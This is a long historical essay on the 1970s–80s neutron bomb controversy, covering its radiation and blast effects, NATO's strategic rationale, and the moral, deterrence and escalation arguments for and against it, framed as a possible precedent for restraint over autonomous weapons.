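# The neutron bomb as a precedent for restraint in military AI

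## What the neutron bomb was and why NATO wanted it

"Neutron bomb" is the popular name for the enhanced-radiation weapon, a small nuclear warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation, and less as blast and heat, than an ordinary warhead of the same power. The United States developed it to kill the crews of Soviet tanks if they invaded West Germany. It set off an international dispute in 1977 and 1978, when President Jimmy Carter leaned towards building it and then put off the decision. Another dispute followed in 1981, when President Ronald Reagan ordered production.

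Some people remember the neutron bomb as a weapon that governments gave up because it was immoral. They see it as a hopeful precedent for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Whether they remember it accurately depends partly on what the bomb did and on the military problem it was supposed to solve.

### Blast, heat and radiation

The versions of the neutron bomb at the centre of the dispute were a warhead for the Lance, a short-range Army missile, and a shell for the Army's eight-inch howitzer. Despite the name, neither was a bomb dropped from aircraft. Both were battlefield nuclear weapons (officials at the time said "tactical"), meaning short-range weapons for use against armies in the field. Their power was around one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. That was small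 for a nuclear weapon but much larger than any conventional bomb. One of the largest conventional bombs has the force of 11 tons of TNT, according to *A Neutron Bomb Is Not a Death Ray* (2024), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

Every nuclear explosion releases its energy as blast, heat, prompt radiation (neutrons and gamma rays emitted in the first minute) and the lingering radioactivity of fallout. For an ordinary burst in the kiloton range, the split is about 50% blast, 35% heat, 5% prompt radiation and 10% fallout, according to *Effects of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a U.S. Army field manual. A neutron warhead shifts much of the blast and heat into prompt radiation, which the Army puts at about 45% of the total energy. The defence writer Fred Kaplan (1978) gave lower figures in *Armas de radiación intensiva*, the Spanish text of his *Scientific American* article *Enhanced-Radiation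 Weapons*, with 30% for the Lance warhead and the weaker eight-inch shells and about 40% for the strongest shell.

| Form of energy | Ordinary warhead | Neutron warhead, U.S. Army figures | Neutron warhead, Kaplan's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Heat | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Prompt radiation | 5% | 45% | 30% |
| Fallout | 10% | 5% | 5% |

By either set of numbers, at least half of the energy still came out as blast and heat. The journalist Wayne Biddle (1981), in *Neutron Bomb*, put that share at about 65% after interviewing Pentagon officials. One of them, the general in charge of the Army's tactical nuclear policy, told him that a distant observer could not tell a neutron burst from a standard one.

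A much higher figure, 80% prompt radiation, also circulated during the dispute. Lieutenant Colonel Alex Vardamis quoted it from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *The Neutron Warhead*, an article for the US Army War College's journal. Kaplan and Biddle both apply the figure to a hypothetical weapon that would draw all its energy from fusion, which the Army was not buying. Anyone who applied it to the Army's weapon would have expected hardly any blast.

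The trade is easier to see in distances than in percentages. The Army expected a dose of 8,000 rads, the unit of radiation dose used at the time, to disable a soldier permanently within minutes. The first two rows below are Kaplan's. The third comes from a table by Samuel Cohen, the weapon's inventor, which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reprinted in *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978). Cohen's table covers a burst 500 feet up, and its distances are converted here from feet to metres.

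| Radius in metres | 1 kiloton, ordinary | 10 kilotons, ordinary | 1 kiloton, neutron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of 8,000 rads | 375 | 630 | 850 |
| Dose of 150 rads | 900 | 1,285 | 1,700 |
| Blast of 4 pounds per square inch | 610 | 1,220 | 550 |

The neutron bomb still destroyed buildings, though over a smaller area than the warhead it was meant to replace, so the slogan that it killed people and left property standing was wrong. The blast from a one-kiloton neutron warhead reached four pounds per square inch out to 550 metres, compared with 610 metres for an ordinary one-kiloton warhead. That pressure is a little under the level at which the Army expects most buildings to suffer moderate to severe damage. To reach as many tank crews without the neutron warhead, the Army would have needed roughly ten kilotons, which would have damaged buildings over about five times the area.

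How much the neutron bomb reduced blast damage depended on the height of the explosion, and its inventor, Cohen, and the Army described different heights. In Cohen's table, a burst at 3,000 feet produces no four-pound blast on the ground, though the 8,000-rad circle also shrinks, to 1,000 feet. Cohen insisted that this was the proper height. Biddle reported that Pentagon fact sheets suggested 100 feet, a height at which most nearby buildings would certainly be damaged.

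Only small nuclear weapons kill mainly by prompt radiation. Blast reaches much further as yield increases. By the U.S. Army's figures, the pressure that wrecks most buildings extends 0.7 kilometres from an ordinary one-kiloton air burst and 3.2 kilometres from a 100-kiloton one. The reach of prompt radiation barely grows, because air absorbs neutrons, and above about 50 kilotons the Army manual treats it as negligible. Kaplan concluded that any nuclear weapon below two kilotons kills mainly by prompt radiation and could fairly be called a neutron bomb. On that view, the new warhead increased an effect that small warheads already had.

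### What the radiation does to people

According to Kaplan, a person who receives 8,000 rads collapses within five minutes, never recovers the ability to do physical work and dies in a day or two. At 3,000 rads, the victim collapses just as fast but may partly recover after half an hour and then die within four to six days. At 650 rads, the decline begins within two hours. Some of these victims might respond to medical treatment, and the others die after a couple of weeks. Time's *How the Neut Came to Be* lists the symptoms as vomiting, fever, haemorrhage and convulsions. A dose of 150 rads kills about one person in ten, and the survivors have a high rate of cancer.

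These thresholds were uncertain. The 8,000-rad figure came from government tests on rhesus monkeys, and Biddle warned that very little information existed on how toxic neutrons are to humans.

Kaplan estimated that a tank would cut its crew's radiation dose by about half. Civilians in cellars would be better protected than that, but civilians above ground would not, and the second row of the table matters most for them. A one-kiloton neutron burst would knock down fewer German houses than a ten-kiloton ordinary burst, but it would deliver a dangerous dose of 150 rads out to 1,700 metres, covering nearly twice the area that the ordinary burst would. Biddle cites an estimate by the ecologist Arthur Westing that a one-kiloton neutron burst at 650 feet would kill trees over 500 acres and, in time, half the animals over more than 1,200.

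The share of the neutron bomb's energy released as fallout was half that of an ordinary warhead, and a burst in the air leaves little fallout nearby. Troops could re-enter the area within hours, which strongly appealed to an army that expected to fight on its allies' land.

### NATO's tank problem

NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, faced the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies across the border between the two Germanies. The Pact had far more tanks. Biddle counted 19,700 Soviet tanks behind the East German frontier against about 11,000 for NATO. The Heritage Foundation, using *Newsweek*'s figures from April 1978, gave the Pact 20,500 tanks against 7,000 and 10,000 artillery pieces against 2,700. The two counts differ, evidently because they include different things. Kaplan thought that NATO's antitank weapons made up for the imbalance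 and that an attacker needs a large superiority to win, but NATO's generals planned for a Pact breakthrough across the north German plain.

NATO had long relied on nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet threat. In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower adopted massive retaliation, the threat to meet Soviet aggression with the full American strategic arsenal, and authorised battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe, where the stock eventually reached about 7,000. As the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, the threat of an automatic all-out response became harder to believe, and in 1968 NATO adopted flexible response. Under that strategy it would meet an attack first with conventional forces, then with battlefield nuclear weapons, and only then with the strategic arsenal.

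The middle step was a problem because howitzers with a range of about 20 miles and missiles with a range of about 75 would be firing at tanks that had already crossed the border, so many of the warheads would explode in West Germany. In a 1955 NATO exercise named Carte Blanche, planners assumed that the two sides would use 335 nuclear weapons in the first 48 hours, 268 of them on West German territory, and estimated that 1.5 million Germans would be killed and 3.5 million wounded. (Biddle's figure of five million civilian casualties in war games is presumably the same count.) Helmut Schmidt, later the West German chancellor, said in 1962 that using such weapons "will not defend Europe, but destroy it."

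American officials had reached much the same view. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, ordered a study of battlefield nuclear war and, by Kaplan's account, concluded that both sides would lose and millions of civilians would die. Nuclear weapons would not reduce the number of soldiers NATO needed, because it would have to replace those killed by Soviet nuclear weapons. McNamara put money into conventional forces and stopped funding a new generation of battlefield warheads, though he accepted the Lance.

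By the 1970s, NATO's strategy relied on weapons that its own members dreaded using. On Kaplan's figures, the existing eight-inch shells had yields of five to ten kilotons and the Lance warheads up to 100, for use in a country with more than 650 people to the square mile. In *The Neutron Bomb*, a staff-college paper, Major Vincent Bristow (1979), an Air Force officer who favoured the weapon, described a landscape in which each village bordered the next. Vardamis reported that some people thought the existing warheads almost unusable because they would cause so much collateral damage, the military term for harm to civilians, friendly troops and buildings near a target.

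Deterrence depends on the other side believing the threat. Supporters of the neutron warhead reasoned that Soviet planners would doubt a threat to devastate West Germany while defending it, and would take more seriously a weapon that NATO might really fire. Computer war games at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, suggested that stopping a Soviet armoured division would take 10 to 40 ordinary nuclear warheads, or about half as many neutron warheads. Biddle noted that such models reflect the assumptions of the people who program them.

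The objection to this argument was that a weapon a president would find easier to use might bring on nuclear war sooner. People at the time called this lowering the nuclear threshold, the point in a war at which a side is willing to use nuclear weapons. Bristow conceded this and counted it as a strength, because a more likely response makes a better deterrent. Cohen also argued that the weapon was more humane.

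### From Cohen's slide rule to the 1976 request

Most accounts credit the idea to Cohen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, who was consulting for Livermore in 1958. He always claimed to have worked out the concept in 15 or 20 minutes with a slide rule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). But Kaplan wrote that scientists had known of the possibility since soon after the invention of the hydrogen bomb. The Heritage Foundation mentions a crude neutron shell that the Army planned for its 280-millimetre gun in 1954 and then dropped. Biddle dates Cohen's notion to the mid-1950s and the laboratory's work, which the physicist Edward Teller urged, to around 1957. Cohen did at least as much to promote the idea as to originate it, and he kept promoting it for the rest of his life.

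None of this was very secret. The *Washington Post* described low-yield radiation weapons in detail in July 1959. The same year, *US News & World Report* used the phrase "neutron bomb" and called the weapon a death ray. Congress openly debated the weapon between 1960 and 1963.

Sources disagree on the date of the first test. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 1962, while Time and the Heritage Foundation give 1963. The better date is 1962. Both sources for 1963 come from the years of the public dispute, when less information was available, and the Heritage Foundation claims only that a prototype of the *modern* weapon was detonated in Nevada that year, which leaves room for an earlier, cruder device. Livermore's first experiment took place underground in 1962, and designs for a weapon an army could use followed in 1963.

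The test succeeded, but almost nobody in Washington wanted the weapon. The laboratories could not persuade the Pentagon to replace its existing battlefield warheads with more expensive neutron ones, and the Kennedy administration was intent on building up conventional forces in Europe.

The first neutron warhead to enter service was designed to destroy incoming Soviet warheads, not tanks. It armed Sprint, a short-range interceptor that would have exploded over American territory, so a small warhead that relied on neutrons rather than a large blast suited it well. The Army fielded Sprint for a few months and retired the warhead in 1975, when it shut the system down. The deployment apparently caused none of the uproar that a later neutron weapon did.

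Sprint also helped revive the battlefield version. After a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defences, some weapons scientists began to think about adapting the Sprint warhead for use against armies, Kaplan wrote. They gained some support from James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973. According to Kaplan, Schlesinger mainly wanted stronger conventional forces, and he funded new battlefield nuclear weapons in return for the support of the laboratories, the Pentagon's nuclear officials and their friends in Congress. He also wanted presidents to have more nuclear options short of all-out war, and a low-damage warhead fitted that aim. In Time's simpler account, which is compatible with Kaplan's, Schlesinger decided that NATO's nuclear weapons were losing their power to deter, and in 1975 persuaded President Gerald Ford to pay for at least two neutron devices, at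 about $1 million apiece, twice the price of ordinary warheads.

In 1976 the Defense Department asked the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency that then made American nuclear weapons, to go ahead with a neutron warhead for the Lance missile (the W70-3) and a neutron shell for the eight-inch howitzer (the W79). President Ford signed the funding request in November, the month he lost the election to Carter. The United States had presented the Lance programme to its NATO allies that year as a routine improvement, but Carter and his transition team did not know about it, as the historian Frank Viola found in declassified papers (*The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, 2015). Congress heard public testimony in early 1977, but hardly anyone paid attention to it until a newspaper story that June.

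### Dates, 1977 to 2003

In this chronology, stockpiling means building a weapon and storing it at home, and deployment means placing it with the forces that would use it. In April 1978 Carter deferred production of the parts that enhanced the radiation, but he did not cancel the programme. The date of the Chinese test comes from *Understanding the Effects of ERWs and Salted Devices*, published by HDIAC, a Pentagon information centre. Nearly all the other dates come from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

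- **6 June 1977:** The *Washington Post* reports that the budget contains money for a "neutron killer warhead".
- **12 July 1977:** Carter says that the weapon ought to be one of America's options.
- **November 1977:** Congress authorises and funds production.
- **March 1978:** Carter cancels the NATO meeting due to announce a compromise on production and deployment.
- **7 April 1978:** Carter announces the deferral.
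- **1978:** The United States starts work on new Lance and eight-inch warheads that it can later convert into neutron weapons.
- **December 1979:** NATO agrees to accept 572 new American medium-range missiles in answer to the Soviet SS-20.
- **February 1981:** Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, says that the United States will very probably want to deploy neutron weapons in Europe.
- **August 1981:** Reagan announces production, with the warheads to stay in storage in the United States.
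- **1982:** France begins production of a neutron weapon.
- **1986:** France cancels its programme.
- **29 September 1988:** China tests a neutron weapon, which it does not deploy.
- **May 1990:** President George H. W. Bush cancels the planned replacements for the Lance and artillery warheads in Europe.
- **September 1991:** Bush orders the elimination of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons.
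- **1992:** The United States withdraws its battlefield nuclear weapons.
- **1995:** The Army hands its nuclear warheads to the Department of Energy for destruction.
- **2003:** The United States destroys its last nuclear artillery shell, a W79.

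## The case for the neutron bomb as the more humane weapon

Samuel Cohen called the neutron bomb "the most moral weapon ever invented" and held that view until he died in 2010. Most other supporters made more modest claims: that it would do less harm to German civilians than NATO's existing nuclear warheads, and that it would make war less likely. Both claims are worth taking seriously, and published figures support part of the first.

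### Seoul, 1951

By his own account, Cohen got the idea from the Korean War. When he visited Seoul for RAND in 1951, shelling and bombing had largely destroyed the city, and children drank from gutters that served as sewers. It looked to him much like the photographs he had seen of Hiroshima. He expected wars to continue and wondered whether "some kind of nuclear weapon" might spare cities and the people in them. *Profits of Fear*, by the journalist Charles Platt (2005), bases this story on conversations with Cohen and on *Shame*, the memoir Cohen self-published in 2000.

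Cohen is the only source for the story, and seven years passed between the visit and his 1958 slide-rule calculation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group he despised, his memoir also traced his views on nuclear weapons to an abusive childhood. In *L'uomo delle tre bombe*, a 2004 interview with the Italian newspaper La Stampa, he admitted that the firebombing of Japan had not troubled him during the war and said that it should have.

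Still, the Seoul story fits what Cohen did next. In 1952 he joined an Air Force group in Wiesbaden that was working out which nuclear weapons NATO needed. He recalled in *Bush's New Nuclear Plan* (2002) that he left "somewhat disgusted" because the officers had no interest in small warheads that would spare German civilians. He is the only source for this as well, but he did spend the following decades arguing for smaller weapons.

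Cohen told La Stampa that he invented the bomb for limited wars like those in Korea and Vietnam. By Platt's account, physicists at Caltech told him that the world would never forgive the United States for using another nuclear weapon on Asians, so he took the idea to the Pentagon's planners for Europe instead. They objected that the weapon would do so little damage that they couldn't tell from photographs afterwards whether a strike had worked.

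### Cohen's moral argument

Cohen began by conceding to his critics, in a passage that the Heritage Foundation reprinted, that using any military weapon is immoral because the victims are mostly ordinary people who happen to be on the other side. He considered war itself far more obscene than any difference between ways of killing. He concluded that preventing war came first, and that a nuclear weapon should be judged by whether it helped prevent war.

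If deterrence failed, NATO would have to fire at tanks in or near German towns, and its existing warheads would kill the townspeople too. Cohen appealed to the just-war principle that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, a principle some supporters of autonomous weapons now also invoke. In his 1983 book *The Truth About the Neutron Bomb*, he defined a discriminate weapon as one "whose effects can be confined mainly to the military target". He thought a neutron warhead that burst high above a tank column met that definition better than an ordinary nuclear shell did, and better even than the conventional bombardment that had levelled Seoul.

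*Revised Edition of Sam Cohen's book Shame is free online* (2006), a post on a strongly pro-nuclear blog, includes the definition among long extracts from the book. The extracts also include a 1961 exchange between Cohen and McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. Bundy said that if the United States had to use nuclear weapons to stop the Red Army, he would favour the biggest it had. Cohen asked, "On our allies' soil?" By Cohen's account, Bundy did not reply.

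Many people found death by radiation especially cruel. Cohen doubted that an irradiated soldier suffers more than one burned by napalm or torn open by shrapnel, and it is hard to say that he was wrong. He went further and argued that neutrons do not maim, so soldiers would either die fairly quickly or recover fully, with no more risk of cancer than from second-hand smoke. As evidence of recovery, he cited two accident victims who had survived doses of 400 to 600 rads and were back to normal within weeks.

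Two survivors are a poor guide to what would happen to thousands of people. According to Army publications cited in *The Neutron Bomb*, Michael Aquino's 1980 doctoral dissertation in political science, a 650-rad dose would kill between 50% and 80% of the people who received it over four to eight weeks, and the survivors would need between a month and a year to recover. A wide ring around each explosion would contain people in that condition. Kaplan expected a high rate of cancer among people who survived much smaller doses.

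Cohen's side had a better answer to the complaint that the bomb killed people and spared property. Bristow wrote that if it is immoral to kill a man and leave his house standing, it does not follow that killing him and destroying his house is moral. Cohen reprinted a 1977 cartoon in which a politician tells physicists to fix the bomb so that it destroys the buildings too.

Cohen also argued the point with a Catholic priest from Harvard, who told him that nuclear weapons were immoral because they were far more destructive than conventional ones. Cohen replied that the neutron bomb was not. Some weeks later he received a medal from Pope Paul VI and took it as the Vatican's recognition of his argument. This was probably wishful, since by Cohen's own account the senior Vatican diplomat at the meeting, Agostino Casaroli, had said only that he was tired and needed to sleep before a speech.

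### Agnew's primer

The most authoritative defence of the weapon in 1977 came from Harold Agnew, director of Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear warheads. He published "A Primer on Enhanced Radiation Weapons" in the December issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine with many readers who opposed nuclear weapons. According to Militarist Monitor's critical profile, *Harold Agnew (1921-2013)*, he argued that neutrons would pass through a tank's armour without damaging it and kill or disable the crew within tens of minutes to hours. Because the weapon did less damage around the target, NATO could use it more selectively, which would help both the defending army and nearby civilians.

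Agnew thought that if the facts had been properly explained, even opponents of nuclear weapons would have had to agree that the neutron bomb was better than "the conventional pure fission bomb". In *Neutron Letter Bombs*, Jeffrey Lewis (2012) called the article a model of clarity with a slight hint of condescension. Its logic holds if NATO is going to keep battlefield nuclear weapons regardless. Someone who wanted NATO to have none could accept every fact in the article and still oppose the new warhead, particularly if it made nuclear war more likely.

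Agnew had been making a similar case for small nuclear weapons for years. In a 1970 talk that Los Alamos Science printed in *The Agnew Years* (1983), he described American attacks on the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam. The Air Force and Navy had flown 657 strike sorties, dropped 2.5 million pounds of bombs and lost nine aircraft without bringing down a single span. He said a guided weapon with a nuclear warhead of less than a kiloton would have brought the bridge down in at most two strike sorties, with comparatively negligible damage to the surroundings.

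Agnew valued small, accurate nuclear weapons mostly for their effectiveness, and did not share Cohen's moral starting point. He had flown with the Hiroshima mission to measure the blast, and in 2005 he said of the bombing that "there are no innocent civilians in war".

### A threat the other side would believe

The deterrence argument was more influential inside NATO than the moral one. It held that Soviet planners would take a more usable weapon more seriously. The Heritage Foundation described the problem with the existing warheads as self-deterrence, meaning that the more indiscriminate they were, the more an attacker with more tanks could count on NATO not using them.

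Supporters expected a second benefit even if NATO never fired the weapon. The threat of neutron warheads would force Soviet commanders to spread out their tanks, and NATO's conventional antitank missiles could then destroy the tanks more easily.

If the argument is right, the neutron bomb saves far more lives by preventing a war than it could save during one. Nobody could check this, because, as Aquino pointed out, the absence of an attack does not show what prevented it, and NATO could not expect the Soviet Union to explain its reasons. The argument still persuaded influential people. Viola found that President Carter wrote to a congressional committee chairman in July 1977 that the warhead would contribute to deterrence, although Carter later gave more weight to the risk of escalation.

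### One kiloton against ten

To estimate how much the weapon would have spared civilians, Cohen and Bristow both compared a one-kiloton neutron warhead with a ten-kiloton ordinary one. The radii below are Cohen's, for a burst at 1,500 feet, converted to metres, and the areas are calculated from them.

| | 1 kiloton, neutron | 10 kilotons, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 8,000-rad dose | 760 m | 760 m |
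| Radius of 650-rad dose | 1,220 m | 1,220 m |
| Radius of blast of 3 pounds per square inch | 460 m | 2,130 m |
| Area receiving 650 rads or more | 4.7 km² | 4.7 km² |
| Area receiving that blast or more | 0.7 km² | 14.3 km² |
| Area receiving either | 4.7 km² | 14.3 km² |

On these figures, the two warheads disable tank crews equally well, but the ordinary one damages buildings over more than twenty times the area. Counting radiation and blast together, the neutron warhead causes harm over about a third as much ground. The fraction is a quarter on Bristow's rounder figures, which give a kill radius of three-quarters of a mile for the neutron warhead and one and a half miles for the ordinary one.

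A third of the area does not necessarily mean a third of the deaths, because someone at the edge of the radiation circle would probably die, while someone at the edge of the blast circle might escape with cuts. But Cohen's table leaves out burns, which would add to the ordinary warhead's toll.

The advantage shrinks if NATO detonates the weapon closer to the ground. By Cohen's figures, at 500 feet the neutron warhead still harms 4.7 square kilometres, but the ordinary one harms only 7.3. Biddle reported that Pentagon fact sheets suggested a burst height of 100 feet.

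The neutron bomb's advantage also shrinks if the measure is a dose that would make a civilian ill. A Gizmodo article on Cohen's invention put that area at about 2.5 square miles (6.5 square kilometres) for a burst at 1,500 feet, a little under half the area that the ordinary warhead would harm. Populated places in Germany were on average little more than a mile apart, so few areas of that size would have contained none. Each warhead would probably have caught only 10 to 20 tanks, and NATO would have needed hundreds of warheads to stop a full invasion.

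Whether the neutron bomb is more humane depends on which warhead it replaces. Cohen's own figures for 1,500 feet show it harming about four times the area that an ordinary warhead of the same one-kiloton yield would. The choice of comparison probably explains why American diplomats disagreed so sharply about it. In interviews from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), David Jones, who worked at the U.S. mission to NATO, remembered the project as "a very humane exercise on our part". Robert McCloskey, then ambassador to the Netherlands, thought it might kill more civilians than other nuclear warheads and defied anyone to present that to the public as a virtue.

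Jones's comparison was better, because most of the existing warheads were probably well above one kiloton. The Heritage Foundation put them at ten to fifty kilotons. Air & Space Forces Magazine does give one kiloton for the older Lance and eight-inch warheads. Even at that yield, at 500 feet, NATO would need nearly four ordinary warheads to deliver 8,000 rads over the area that one neutron warhead covers, and together those four would harm about twice as much ground as the neutron warhead.

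Cohen himself was more critical of the warheads that the United States eventually built. He wrote in 2002 that they were not neutron bombs "in the discriminate sense of the word", and that one of them had a blast radius about two-thirds that of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure is hard to reconcile with a yield of about one kiloton, and Cohen was bitter about the programme by then. But his general complaint is consistent with Kaplan's finding that most of the energy was still released as blast and heat.

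### Musante's letter

All these comparisons count only NATO's warheads. Frederick Musante Jr., a reader in Fairfield, Connecticut, made this point in a sarcastic letter to the *Bulletin*, thanking Agnew for clearing up his misconceptions. He wrote that he had been under the impression that once NATO used neutron bombs the enemy would retaliate with "the other kind of nuclear bomb", and that he supposed this was a technical problem for the enemy to solve. Lewis, who reprinted the letter, called it one of the coldest takedowns he had seen on a letters page.

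Cohen's figures support Musante. They show that choosing a neutron warhead over a ten-kiloton one spares about 9.6 square kilometres. A single Soviet reply with an ordinary ten-kiloton warhead would harm 14.3 square kilometres, about one and a half times the area spared. The weapon's defenders did not expect the Soviet Union to limit the damage from its own weapons. John Scott, an economist at the Army's Strategic Studies Institute whom Bristow quoted with approval, wrote that the Soviets saw no point in making their nuclear weapons smaller and cleaner.

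Scott thought that NATO should do so anyway, because Soviet forces killing West Europeans would not give NATO the right to kill them too. This is a good argument about what NATO should fire, but it does not support the prediction that far fewer civilians would die.

A defender can add that the Soviet Union would presumably have retaliated just as hard against ordinary nuclear warheads, so the neutron bomb would still have left fewer dead in total. That is correct if NATO would have started using nuclear weapons at the same point in a war with either warhead. But the deterrence argument assumes NATO would have been more willing to use the neutron bomb, so it is difficult to make both arguments at once.

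The remaining hope was that the Soviet Union would not retaliate at all. The Heritage Foundation expected NATO to hold its larger warheads in reserve to discourage escalation. NATO's enemies supposedly doubted that it would use those warheads on German soil, though a threat to answer a nuclear attack is more believable than a threat to start one. When La Stampa asked Cohen whether a small nuclear weapon might turn a limited war into a nuclear one, he called Soviet or Chinese entry into such a war "a conjecture", but it was also a conjecture that they would stay out. Former president Dwight Eisenhower, whom Cohen briefed in 1961, told him flatly that using any battlefield nuclear weapon would lead to all-out thermonuclear war.

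NATO might not have shown much restraint either. Jack Robertson, an adviser to Senator Mark Hatfield, who led the Senate opposition to the weapon, told Aquino in 1979 that NATO's contingency plans called for firing neutron and existing warheads at the same time. Robertson was hardly neutral, and Aquino did not cite the plans. But if Robertson was right, NATO's own warheads would have undone much of the reduction in harm before the Soviet Union fired anything.

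## The case against building it

On 13 July 1977, while the Senate was debating the neutron bomb, Herbert Scoville argued against it on public television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb* (1977). Scoville had been a deputy director of the CIA and the technical director of the Pentagon's special weapons project, and was then secretary of the Arms Control Association. He said the weapon would not stop soldiers quickly enough, was not humane and, "foremost of all", might make nuclear war more likely.

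Other opponents added that building the neutron bomb meant valuing property over people and that it would damage arms control. Speakers often combined these different kinds of arguments. The charges of cruelty and valuing property over people were moral objections to this weapon in particular. The fear that a small nuclear war would become a large one applied to every nuclear weapon. The claim that the neutron bomb would not stop tanks was a practical objection, and it was hard to reconcile with the fear that generals would be eager to use it.

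### A weapon easier to fire

Critics who feared nuclear war argued that a president would be more willing to fire a neutron warhead than an existing one, because it would do less damage. They also argued that once either side had fired any nuclear weapon, the war would probably grow until the two superpowers were using their strategic arsenals. Viola treats these two steps separately. Senator Hatfield told reporters that because the weapon was more precise, "there is more temptation to use it", and that once nuclear weapons entered a conventional war, "we're on our way". As Vardamis explained, critics saw the destructiveness of the older warheads as a safeguard, because it made everyone reluctant to fire them.

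Fred Wickner, a Pentagon consultant on nuclear strategy, defended the neutron bomb on television by arguing that the threat to use it would be credible to the Soviet Union. Scoville replied that he did not see how NATO could make the threat more credible without also becoming more likely to carry it out.

Supporters had two answers. Representative Samuel Stratton of New York, the weapon's chief advocate in the House, more or less accepted the point and argued that the best way to avoid using nuclear weapons was "to be prepared to use them". General Niles Fulwyler, the head of the Army's tactical nuclear policy, rejected it, telling Biddle that the decision to go nuclear would be no easier for any president, whatever the type of warhead. It is difficult to hold both positions, because if the type of warhead makes no difference to a president, Soviet planners trying to predict his decision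 have little reason to care about it.

The Federation of American Scientists agreed with Fulwyler on the facts but still opposed the weapon. In *FAS Initiates Petition Drive* (1981), it argued that a president would be almost as reluctant to fire a neutron warhead as any other nuclear warhead, so the weapon would add little to deterrence. It worried more that leaders might come to see neutron warheads as more usable than other nuclear weapons. Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had suggested that they could be used outside Europe. The federation imagined them being used in the Persian Gulf, or at Khe Sanh, the American base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in 1968. Such a strike might work in the short run, but it would break the 36-year record of non-use since Nagasaki, which the federation considered the strongest bar to using nuclear weapons again. It added that the United States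 could survive any war in which nobody used nuclear weapons, and so had the most to lose if they came to seem usable.

This version of the argument holds even if the first strike does not escalate. It applies to the neutron bomb more than to other warheads because the bomb's supporters advertised it as usable. Vardamis had a similar worry. He trusted Carter to remember that a neutron warhead was a full nuclear weapon, but was less sure that a future president losing a battle on friendly territory would.

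The second step, escalation, was harder to settle because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. Representative Ted Weiss of New York, who led the opposition in the House, called escalation "automatic" in *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an April 1978 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The next month Kaplan wrote more cautiously that the weapon was of doubtful use and could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander, thought commanders could keep a nuclear exchange on the battlefield.

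The evidence supports Kaplan's wording. The federation reported that war games of a European conflict overwhelmingly tended towards general destruction. In its arms control statement for 1979, the government judged that a neutron Lance would be no less likely than the existing Lance to provoke Soviet nuclear retaliation. But escalation then counts against the old warheads as much as the new one. *Political and Strategic Implications of the Carter Presidency for Europe* (1977), a paper for the Council of Christian Approaches to Defence and Disarmament, followed this argument to the conclusion that NATO would have to stop relying on battlefield nuclear weapons altogether, since it could hardly depend on them while wanting them to be weapons that nobody would ever choose to fire.

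Representative Robert Sikes of Florida partly agreed with the weapon's opponents. He did not believe anyone could confine a nuclear exchange to the battlefield, and he preferred a Lance missile with a conventional warhead, which could still destroy tanks and would raise the nuclear threshold.

### Crews that fight on

Scoville objected on military grounds that a soldier with a fatal dose of radiation might go on fighting for two hours. John Lehman, a former arms control official who appeared on the same programme and later became Navy secretary, replied that crews might take half an hour to die but would not be "terribly effective" in the meantime. They were probably talking about crews at different distances. On Cohen's figures, a one-kiloton neutron warhead burst at 1,500 feet delivers at least 8,000 rads, the Army's disabling dose, over about 1.8 square kilometres. Crews in a surrounding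 ring of about 2.9 square kilometres would receive between 650 and 8,000 rads. Most of them would die, but many could keep fighting for a time, or recover enough to start again.

The federation expected the Soviet army to plan for dying tank crews. It would give them orders suited to what the federation called "impressed kamikaze" fighters, and send spare crews to take over tanks that still worked.

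Timing was another problem. An Army field manual allowed about 25 hours between a unit's request for nuclear weapons and their firing, and a tank driving cross-country at 30 miles an hour could leave the lethal circle in about a minute. The federation concluded that NATO would have to fire barrages at places where tanks might be. NATO could presumably have requested the weapons early, and the Pentagon spoke of releasing packages of perhaps 30 to 50 nuclear warheads at once. That would reduce the delay, but releasing so many warheads hardly fits the idea of a precise weapon.

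The most important number in the dispute was how many warheads NATO would have needed, and estimates varied enormously. The federation assumed that the Warsaw Pact would attempt six breakthroughs with 1,100 armoured vehicles each, and that each neutron warhead would destroy three vehicles. NATO would then need 2,200 warheads, which would irradiate 28,000 square kilometres, or about 11% of West Germany, and expose more than five million civilians.

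This estimate is high. Its assumption of three vehicles per warhead has good support, since J. Carson Mark, who led weapons design at Los Alamos until 1973, told Biddle that anyone who got three tanks at once would "be happy". But other estimates of 10 to 20 tanks per warhead would reduce the total to between 330 and 660 warheads. The federation also allowed 12.7 square kilometres for each burst, about 40% more than the area in which Kaplan's figures give a dose of 150 rads, and it ignored overlap between bursts.

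The argument holds even with a much lower estimate. If NATO had fired only 330 warheads, nearly 400,000 civilians would have lived in the areas where people in the open would receive 650 rads or more, assuming 4.7 square kilometres per warhead and West Germany's average population density. Many would have fled or sheltered in cellars, but the Soviet army would also have had good reason to keep its tanks close to towns, where more people lived.

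Wickner replied that much of the weapon's value would come without firing it, because its presence would make Soviet tanks disperse, and NATO's existing conventional forces could then stop them. Scoville answered that NATO's existing nuclear weapons already had this effect. Biddle added that if the tanks did spread out, NATO would need more warheads to hit the same number of them.

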